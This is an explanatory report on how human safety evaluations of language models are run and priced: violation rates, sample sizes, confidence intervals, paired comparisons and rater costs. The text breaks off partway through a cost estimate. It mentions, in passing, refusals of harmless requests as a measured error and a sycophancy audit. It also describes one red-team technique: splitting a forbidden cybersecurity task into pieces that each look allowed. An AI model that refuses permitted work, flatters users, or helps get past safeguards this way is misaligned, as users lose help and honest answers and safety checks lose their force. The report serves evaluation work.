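# Cost and sampling in human safety evaluation of language models

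## How a human safety evaluation works

A large language model is a program that writes a response to a user's written prompt. Some responses are harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone who is thinking of suicide. Developers train their models to avoid harmful responses and test them before release. In one such test, a human safety evaluation, people read a sample of the model's outputs and mark the ones that break a written safety policy. An output is one response to one prompt or conversation, and a rating is one person's judgment of one output.

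An automated judge, which is a second language model or a simpler classifier, can rate outputs instead of a person. Automated judges are much cheaper, and many of the safety figures that developers publish come from them. Google DeepMind notes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the development results there come from automated rather than human evaluations, although people also rate outputs during and after training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card carries the same note. Human ratings remain the reference, and *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to check any automated judge against human annotations. Human and automated evaluations follow much the same steps, so the published tables are useful illustrations of both.

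### From a written policy to a violation rate

A human safety evaluation starts with a policy. Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its Gemini models should not produce: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. A list like this is too coarse for raters judging borderline outputs. Goh and colleagues, who test chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency, therefore add examples to each definition and split some categories by severity, so that discriminatory language ranks below outright hate speech. They also fit the policy to the product. A maker of aerospace parts may worry much more about wrong technical answers than about hateful content, while the operator of a companion chatbot has the opposite priority.

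Evaluators next need a set of prompts. Goh and colleagues want each prompt to resemble something a real user might type and to test for a single risk, because a failure on a prompt that mixes several risks is hard to attribute to one of them. Their own test set had 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by inserting the basic ones into templates for attacking a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a set that covers 16 policy areas and seven languages.

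The new version then answers every prompt, and the evaluators must decide whether to test the model alone or with the instructions and safeguards used in deployment. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 both alone and with the system prompt of its consumer website, the standing instructions that precede every conversation there. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it, a more than tenfold difference in the failure rate. OpenAI runs the safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the surrounding safeguards, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet the standard.

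Then people rate the outputs. For example, in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two volunteers each rated 528 items, three candidate responses to each of 176 situations. For each item, they saw the policy in force, the user's situation, the action the system had selected and the response. They gave scores from 0 to 3 for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factuality and overall quality.

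In some human evaluations, raters do not see the policy. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had three to five reviewers compare the answers of two models, and deliberately kept the company's policy from them. This made the verdicts closer to the public's idea of safety, but also more subjective. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot measure how often a model breaks the policy, because the raters have not read it.

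Raters disagree, so their ratings of an output have to be combined into one final verdict, called a label. The simplest way is a majority vote. The volunteers in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* followed a written rule instead. An item went to adjudication if their safety or policy scores differed by two points or more, if they disagreed on whether the response was acceptable or what action to recommend, or if their weighted totals differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule flagged 100 items, nearly a fifth of the total, and the two raters settled those together. Experts also disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged answers to people in serious mental distress, and agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the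 time.

From the labels, evaluators can compute a violation rate, which *NodeSyn* (2026) defines as the percentage of instances considered unsafe. When the prompts are attacks, this is usually called the "attack success rate". Some developers publish the percentage considered safe, under names such as "harmless response rate" or "safe completion rate".

These figures depend on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the observed rate varies with how the testers tried to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and the way they sampled. Anyone reporting a violation rate therefore needs to state which population of prompts it covers.

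### Sampling error

Suppose raters label 500 outputs and find 10 violations, a sample violation rate of 2%. If the evaluators had drawn a different 500 prompts from the same population, they might have found 7 violations, or 14, with no change in the model. This chance variation between samples is called sampling error. If the true rate were 2%, the count would be between 4 and 16 in roughly 19 out of 20 such samples.

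In practice, evaluators have only one sample and don't know the true rate, so they must estimate which true rates could plausibly have produced the 10 violations. They usually do this with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true rate in 95% of repetitions. For 10 violations in 500 outputs, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.6%. A developer that had decided to release the new version only if its true rate was below 3% would still not know whether it qualifies, even though the sample rate is 2%. Evaluating more outputs would narrow the range, but slowly.

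The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the raters misunderstood the policy, or if real users send quite different prompts than those tested, the whole interval may be too high or too low, and its width will not reflect this error.

The number's role in the release decision varies. For child safety, Google DeepMind used launch thresholds that expert teams had set in advance, and Gemini 3 Pro met them. For content policies generally, the company's red teamers compared the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the new model appeared to do worse in automated tests, staff also read the outputs and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious.

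Goh and colleagues do not set a passing score, because tolerable risk differs between organisations and uses. They suggest treating the first results as a baseline. They add that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a product with a poor score may still be fit for release if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely.

### The second error: refusing harmless requests

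A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless. Evaluators therefore also measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. For this they need a separate set of harmless prompts, and they must generate and rate outputs for those prompts too.

A model can give harmful responses more often than another model while refusing fewer benign prompts. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses among the five models compared, but also the lowest refusal rate on benign prompts, at 0%. Claude Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly more often (96.67%) and refused 0.59% of the benign prompts. Judged on only one of these measures, Fable 5.1 would look like either a step backwards or the best of the group. OpenAI plots both measures on one chart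 for this reason, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors in both.

### Three questions and their samples

People who commission a safety evaluation may want to know how often the model fails, whether the new version is worse than the old one, or what kinds of failure exist. Each of these questions requires a different sample.

To learn how often a model fails in use, evaluators need a traffic sample, which is a random draw from real conversations. But the relevant conversations can be very rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random draw of 10,000 messages would contain one such message on average, and the model may well have answered it properly.

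Comparing two versions of a model works best on challenging prompts, which evaluators choose because they are likely to draw out a violation. If both versions handle nearly every prompt well, they are hard to tell apart. Clinicians working with OpenAI rated answers to difficult conversations from a new version of GPT-5 and from the older GPT-4o. They found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health emergencies (677 responses), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507). This is good evidence that the newer model handles hard cases better, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

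A comparison between two versions of a model carries sampling error from both scores. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, most category scores rose between the August and October 2025 versions. The score for sexually exploitative content, for example, went from 0.785 to 0.910. The score for extremism fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925, and whether that is a real regression or noise depends on how many prompts were used. The size of a drop is a poor guide to whether it is real. On Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 percentage points below Claude Opus 5, with margins of error of ±0.73 and ±0.16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In longer conversations about child safety, it scored 5 points below Claude Mythos 5, but the margins were ±6 and ±5 points, and Anthropic treats the results as indistinguishable.

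A comparison also needs the same measurement on both sides. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. A larger sample does not fix this. The clean design is to give both systems the same prompts and have the same raters judge the responses under the same policy.

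Developers use red teaming to find out what kinds of failure exist. Testers deliberately hunt for weaknesses and change tactics as they go. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1 for Anthropic and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational and that the policy allowed individually. A fixed list of single prompts would probably have missed this weakness. But dividing 11 by 6,500 would not give a violation rate for any population, because the testers chose each request based on the last answer.

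Red teaming has one advantage over random sampling. Kaur notes that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, whereas a sample with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence about whether another approach could elicit a rare harm.

### The $50,000 illustration

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) illustrates the cost of human evaluation with an example of 10,000 prompt-response pairs. At $5 per human judgment, each iteration would cost $50,000, which the paper calls prohibitively expensive. An automated judge at $0.01 or less per evaluation would evaluate the same pairs for at most $100.

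This scenario is illustrative and concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its figures are not measured costs. They appear in the introduction to a paper on how to divide a fixed number of queries to an automated judge among many outputs, where they show why such a judge would be useful. The paper does not argue that a safety evaluation needs 10,000 outputs.

Human evaluations can be much smaller in practice. The clinicians' review for OpenAI covered just over 1,800 responses, and Goh and colleagues recommend starting small and keeping the test set manageable for manual review.

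The multiplication is still useful because it separates two largely unrelated quantities. The number of outputs depends on how precise the answer has to be, and the price of a judgment depends mostly on who the raters are and how long they need. The scenario also includes only one judgment per output. With three raters per output, the total would be $150,000, and the sample would still contain 10,000 outputs.

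## How many outputs a given precision requires

Under ordinary sampling theory, a developer needs close to 10,000 outputs, the number in Saha and colleagues' example, to measure a violation rate of about 2% to within a fraction of a percentage point or to detect that a new version is slightly worse than the old one.

### Measuring one violation rate

Score each output 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. If the true violation rate is p, the variance of a single score (a measure of how widely scores scatter) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outputs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Writing z for 1.96 and d for the margin of error, we have d = z√(p(1 − p)/n), and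 therefore

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose evaluators expect a violation rate of 2% and want a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so that a measured rate of 2% would mean the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. They need 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025, or about 3,000 outputs. A margin of 0.3 points requires about 8,400.

Halving the margin from 0.5 to 0.25 points quadruples the required sample, from about 3,000 outputs to about 12,000, because d is squared in the formula. Chance errors partly cancel, so when the sample grows fourfold, the typical error in the count of violations only doubles, and the error in the rate falls by half.

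The calculation requires a guess at p, the rate the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators usually base it on the previous version or a small pilot. A bad guess can make the sample too small. If the true rate is 4%, a half-point margin requires 5,900 outputs, nearly twice the number planned.

### Telling two versions apart

More often the developer wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. If each version answers its own sample of n prompts, the variances of the two measured rates add, so the standard error of their difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates.

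The evaluators also have to decide how often they can tolerate being wrong. By convention, they announce a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are in fact equal. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed difference below that line half the time. For the observed difference to clear the line in 80% of samples, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That 80% is the power of the evaluation, and the sample size per version is

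n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have a good chance of detecting a difference in violation rate between two versions of a model, a developer needs about 2,300 outputs from each version if the rates are 2% and 1%, and about 10,800 from each if they are 2% and 1.5%.

This number depends on the type of test and its power. A one-sided test, which can detect only a worsening, requires about 8,500 outputs per version, while raising the power of the two-sided test to 90% requires about 14,400. The number also depends on the starting rate. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% violation rate from 0.5% with a two-sided test requires 4,670 prompts per version. The public test sets are far smaller. AdvBench has 520 attack prompts and HarmBench has 400, and Kaur's simulations indicate that tests using them would detect that halving only 23% and 19% of the time, respectively.

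OpenAI's extremism score fell by 0.8 points. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, then by the same formula, reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 16,000 prompts per version, in separate samples.

A comparison that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the versions are equally safe. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes this point about preference studies, in which people choose the better of two answers. The same inverse-square law applies to these studies. If people prefer one model's answers 56% of the time, a study needs about 730 judgments, not counting ties, to detect the preference with 90% power. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often had too few judgments and should not be read as showing that the models are equal. This mistake is especially tempting in a release decision, because a finding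 of "no significant regression" allows the new version to be released.

### Ten policy categories

An overall violation rate can hide a serious problem in one part of the policy, so developers usually report results by category. With ten categories and 1,000 outputs in each, the total is again 10,000.

At a violation rate of 2%, 10,000 outputs give a margin of about 0.3 points for the overall rate, if the categories count equally. The 1,000 outputs in a single category give a margin of about 0.9 points. Raters would find around 20 violations among them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. Comparing two versions of a model within a category is less precise. With 1,000 outputs per version, the evaluation would have 80% power only if the category's rate rose from 2% to about 4.2%, so it could easily miss a smaller increase. A half-point margin in every category would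 take 30,000 outputs in total.

Testing ten categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the categories vary independently, testing each at the 5% level gives a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one "significant" difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each category at 0.5% instead. Keeping 80% power in each category then takes about 70% more outputs.

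Two other corrections miss fewer real changes than Bonferroni. With ten comparisons, Holm's procedure tests the most significant difference at a tenth of 5%, the next at a ninth of 5%, and so on, stopping at the first difference that isn't significant. It still keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either correction to all the comparisons a user runs.

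Any such correction makes it easier to miss a real regression, which may be a worse error in safety work than a false alarm. If a category appears to have regressed before correction, a developer could reasonably draw a fresh sample there and apply the stricter standard only to that second sample.

### When violations are few or absent

The margin formula relies on the normal approximation, the assumption that sample rates scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. This works well when raters find 200 violations but badly when they find one or two, because the count cannot fall below zero and the scatter is therefore lopsided. One violation in 1,000 outputs gives a rate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.2 percentage points, so the interval starts below zero. If raters find no violations, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

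A 95% interval of this kind can miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and each sample has 1,000 outputs. About 37% of samples will contain no violations, and the intervals calculated from those samples will all exclude the true rate. Overall, the interval will contain the true rate about 63% of the time.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe are misleading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated evaluations of language models (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). With 100 questions, the 95% interval covered the true score 92.5% of the time. The simulated models had true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this figure overstates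 coverage for violation rates, which sit near zero, where the interval is least reliable.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found similar results for text classifiers. The normal interval and the simple bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the observed data to see how much the result varies, were among the least accurate methods. The bootstrap cannot help when the data contain no violations, because every draw will also contain none.

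The usual replacement is the Wilson interval. For k violations in n outputs, its two ends are

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The normal interval uses a standard error computed from the observed rate, which is zero when there are no violations. Wilson's method computes the standard error that each possible true rate would produce, and keeps the rates whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 times that standard error. For one violation in 1,000 outputs, this gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.56%. The Agresti–Coull interval is a quick approximation that adds two violations and two clean outputs to the data and then applies the normal interval's formula.

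The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the "exact" interval, uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually a little wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. Kaur recommends the exact interval for safety tests that find no violations. There is some case for using the wider interval with a release threshold. The choice hardly matters with 200 violations in 10,000 outputs, where the normal interval is 1.73% to 2.27% and the Wilson interval is 1.74% to 2.29%.

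If raters find no violations in n outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is approximately 3/n, known as the "rule of three". The bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean outputs in a row at a true rate of p, equal to 5% and solving for p. If raters find no violations in 10,000 outputs, for example, the true rate for that population of prompts is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that bound, a service with ten million conversations a day would still produce about 3,000 violations daily.

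Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to describe what their study at OpenAI could detect. They generated new responses to roughly 100,000 public conversations and had an automated judge grade them. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of responses would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

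Measuring how often a failure happens takes many more outputs than seeing it once. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of outputs needed to keep the margin at a fixed fraction of the rate is inversely proportional to the rate. The following table gives the numbers for a margin of a quarter of the rate, such as 2% plus or minus half a percentage point.

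| True violation rate | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one violation | Outputs for a margin of a quarter of the rate | Chance of no violations in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 3,000 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 61,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 615,000 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 6.1 million | 90% |

Ten thousand outputs are therefore ample for estimating a violation rate of 2%, barely useful for 0.01% and almost useless for 0.001%. Kaur reaches the same conclusion by asking how far a run without violations should shift someone's beliefs. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 outputs without a violation double the odds in favour of the lower rate. If the true rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, it takes 13,862 such outputs to double the odds.

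### Giving both versions the same prompts

The figure of 10,800 outputs per version assumed a separate sample of prompts for each version. Evaluators can usually reach the same precision with fewer outputs by giving both versions the same prompts. If the sample contains many difficult prompts, both versions will do worse, but the difference between them will change little. In the earlier formula, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance, which measures how much the two versions' scores rise and fall together.

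With yes-or-no labels there is a simpler way to see it. A prompt on which both versions break the policy, or neither does, favours neither version. Only the prompts on which they differ count. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the old version breaks the policy and c the share on which only the new one does. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is then about

n = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

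where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding.

At the same rates as before, 2% for the old version and 1.5% for the new one, the formula again gives 10,800 prompts if the two versions' violations occur independently. If 1% of prompts make both versions fail, then b is 1%, c is 0.5%, and the evaluation needs only about 4,700 prompts. Raters would read 9,400 outputs in total instead of 21,600. The result would depend on the roughly 70 prompts on which only one version fails, about 47 for the old version and 23 or 24 for the new one.

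The saving depends on how often both versions fail on the same prompt, which evaluators can only guess unless they have prompt-by-prompt labels from earlier versions. If both failed on just 0.5% of prompts, the requirement would be about 7,800.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024, Anthropic) recommends paired analysis wherever practicable, because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. It also suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from an example that aims to detect a three-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, although the paper's formula gives only about 730 questions for that example. A three-point increase would raise a 2% violation rate to 5%, so a test large enough to rank models on mathematics may be much too small to compare their safety.

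*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the results of more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. For many of these tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score. In an unpaired comparison of two similar models, it would be about 1.4 times as large, so pairing removed roughly half the variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowered it to between 2 and 4 points.

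These results may not carry over to safety. Wang's data come entirely from correctness tests, where scores are rarely as close to 0% or 100% as a 2% violation rate is. Averaging is also much less attractive with human raters, because someone has to read every additional answer to a safety prompt, while a computer can grade another thousand programs at almost no cost.

### Several outputs from one prompt

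The sample sizes so far are for independent outputs. But good prompts take work to write, so evaluators often run each one several times or turn it into many variants, and the resulting outputs are not independent. Some prompts nearly always draw out a violation and others never do, so a second output from the same prompt adds less information than an output from a new one.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how similar the labels from one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than labels from different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. With m outputs per prompt, each output is correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the estimated violation rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

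design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 prompts ten times each and the within-prompt correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 outputs give the same precision as about 1,800 independent ones. At a 2% violation rate, the margin of error is 0.6 points instead of 0.3. Running each prompt a hundred times would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by the within-prompt correlation, which is 2,000 here. With 10,000 ratings, evaluators get the most precise estimate of the rate by rating one output from each of 10,000 different prompts.

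Some safety data suggest that a correlation of around 0.5 is realistic. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. An automated judge marked 7.5% of the responses as unsafe. If the unsafe responses had been spread randomly across prompts, about 1,840 prompts would have had at least one, but only 771 did. A beta-binomial model, the standard model for clustered counts like these, fits those figures with a within-prompt correlation of about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of responses.

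Other studies report lower correlations but use more responses per prompt, so their effective sample sizes are still much smaller than their total number of responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.171, those responses are worth about 1,716 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026) uses 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, and a correlation of 0.258 makes its 2,400 responses worth 407 independent ones.

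Using variants of one prompt also makes a score less precise than the number of outputs suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test built from templates, where names and numbers change but the wording stays mostly the same. When a sample of 100 problems came from only ten templates, the score's standard deviation between samples was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 when each problem came from its own template. An ordinary 95% interval covered the true score only 51% of the time in the ten-template samples. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. In a programming test, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only 0.037, so evaluators can't assume the same correlation for every kind of grouping.

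Outputs produced with attack templates in safety testing may also be correlated. Goh and colleagues' 33,600 attack prompts are 21 versions of each of 1,600 basic prompts. If outputs from the same basic prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would give about the same precision as 3,050 independent outputs. Shared attack templates would also add correlation between outputs from different basic prompts.

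Published results do not always include the numbers needed for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate the violation rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

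Repeating prompts does help evaluators find the ones that fail only occasionally. When Broadwater and Broadwater ran their prompts 150 times each, the rate of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled to 1,554. Evaluators looking for weaknesses to fix might want that information, even though the repetition does little to make the rate more precise.

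For outputs that share prompts or templates, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group as the unit of sampling. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method needs a fair number of groups. When Qiu used a similar method, resampling whole templates, with only ten templates, the intervals covered the true value just 85% of the time. Qiu advises estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations and choosing the number of templates, as well as the number of problems, before running the test.

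*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same questions repeatedly can make the first estimate as precise as needed. The second also depends on which questions were chosen, so its error bars are wider, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. A developer deciding on a release normally needs the second estimate, because users will also enter prompts that were not in the test.

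NIST says that no single formula suits every evaluation, and that evaluators should choose a method to fit their purpose and state their assumptions. A separate NIST draft on automated benchmarks recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with every score, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. For a violation rate, a reader also needs the numbers of violations, distinct prompts and outputs per prompt. Without them, the reader can't tell whether "2% of 10,000 outputs" has a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points or more than twice that.

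## What a safety label costs and how large published evaluations are

The $50,000 example used a price of $5 per judgment. In published studies, one human rating has cost as little as 2 cents and as much as $190. Most of that spread comes from the time each rating takes and the rater's hourly pay. The rest comes from work that the hourly rate doesn't cover, such as training raters and settling their disputes.

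For an evaluation of N outputs, the cost of one label is roughly

cost per label = k × t × w × (1 + s) + a + F/N

where k is the number of ratings per output, t is the time per rating in hours, and w is hourly pay. The surcharge s covers costs that grow with rating time: platform fees, test questions with known answers, and paid breaks. The average cost of adjudication per output is a, and F is the fixed cost of training.

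### Rating time and pay

The cheapest ratings are quick checks that need no special training. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates made 10,800 judgments of whether a model's answer was correct. Each worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card, which comes to six seconds and 2 cents per judgment. Labelling short comments takes longer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at $416, or 8.3 cents each, compared with a tenth of a cent for a label from a language model. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, 8.3 cents covers about 25 seconds of work.

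A chat answer may run to several paragraphs, and the rater has to apply a policy to it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, reports one of the few documented times for checking such material. Undergraduates checking its test items took about 2.5 minutes for a single exchange and 6 minutes for a longer conversation. They earned $5 an hour, so a single exchange cost 21 cents to check. At $15 an hour, it would cost 63 cents.

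Raters can work faster when they answer a narrower question. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), crowdworkers saw an automated judge's verdict on a conversation and marked whether they agreed with it. The study covered 300 conversations with three annotators and cost about $135 at $15 an hour. If all three read every conversation, each check took about 36 seconds and cost about 15 cents. However, a rater who has already seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it.

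Specialists' pay varies widely, partly by country. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) paid licensed US therapists, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, $30 an hour to write responses, not to rate them. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, paid legal experts the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour for validation work. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, paid physicians about 860,000 yen for a planned 80 hours of writing and reviewing cases, or about $70 an hour at 150 yen to the dollar. The plan allowed 15 minutes for each review.

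The largest valuation of expert time comes from law. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers made 3,069 judgments of legal documents. The researchers valued some of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour and some at $1,000, for a total of about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. Much of the work was pro bono, so nobody paid this amount.

In that study, choosing the better of two documents took less than half as long as scoring one against a detailed list of criteria, and it recovered the intended order of quality much better. A safety evaluation can use such comparisons to learn which of two model versions people prefer, but not to estimate a violation rate, because both answers in a pair may break the policy, or neither may.

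Long conversations take a long time to rate, whoever reads them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) limited each simulated conversation to 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians would spend on it. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 4,000 words take about 17 minutes. The clinicians then completed a form with 30 items on the chatbot's safety and four on the simulated user.

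The record of an AI agent's work can be far longer than that. Reading a 40,000-word log in full would take nearly three hours and cost almost $200 at $70 an hour. Evaluators may be able to skim such a log, but they need some assurance that they haven't skipped a violation.

The $190 rating comes from *TN-Eval* (2025), which paid that amount for one therapist's evaluation of one set of therapy notes. At $70 an hour, $190 would cover 2.7 hours of work, so the figure may include more than the evaluation itself. *TN-Eval* attributes its small size to the cost of licensed therapists.

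Studies report hourly pay more often than rating time, but calculating the price per rating requires both. OpenAI reports neither for the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in 2025. Some studies pay by the session. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), for example, paid $65 per session. Calculating the price per rating from a session rate also requires the number of items in a session.

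### Costs beyond the hourly rate

Evaluators often pay for ratings they can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers interpreted the word "they" in short texts for $41 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the work of those who performed badly but still had to pay them, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students, at $69 per 100, were cheaper than crowdworkers once the discarded work was counted.

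Evaluators can find careless raters by mixing in test questions with known answers, but they also have to pay for the time spent on those questions. They can also look for suspicious patterns in the ratings. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* set a rule in advance to exclude anyone whose scores on a ten-point scale hardly varied.

Training annotators takes a fixed amount of work, so it makes up a larger share of the total in small studies. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and two researchers each rate the same five practice transcripts, then reviewed the clinicians' results with them individually. The 40 practice ratings added about 8% to the 478 in the main study, not counting the feedback sessions. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), annotators completed three onboarding stages before scoring between 23 and 100 conversation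 turns each.

The cost of resolving disagreements between raters depends mainly on the rule used. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate every conversation on five dimensions, which gave 450 verdicts. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 and split two to one on 113, for which the researchers took the majority rating. The remaining verdict split three ways, and the researchers used the psychologist's rating. Vowels and colleagues used a more expensive rule, sending ties and discrepancies to two researchers who went back to the transcript.

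Raters who read about suicide, abuse or violence all day may also need support. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had access to their employer's mental health services during the study and a debriefing afterwards. An employer that already runs such a service may pay little extra, but a developer hiring temporary raters would have to arrange it. Counselling, shorter shifts and paid breaks all add to the price, but the studies here include no figures for these costs.

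Published budgets can also leave out the value of volunteer labour. Six people with mental health backgrounds rated dialogues for *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025). The stated rate was 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, but four of the six, including two licensed counsellors, were unpaid. A company repeating the evaluation before every release would probably have to pay all its raters.

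### Two prices for 10,000 outputs

The following estimates apply these components to two kinds of work.

For short chat answers, suppose trained generalists earn $15 an hour and need 2.5 minutes per answer, the time from *SafeTutors*. Twenty raters each receive four hours of paid training. Test questions add 10% to the rating time, paid breaks add another 10%, and the platform charges a fee of 30% on all the raters' pay. Assume also that each answer gets three ratings, that a tenth of the answers are disputed, and that a senior reviewer on $40 an hour spends five minutes on each disputed answer.

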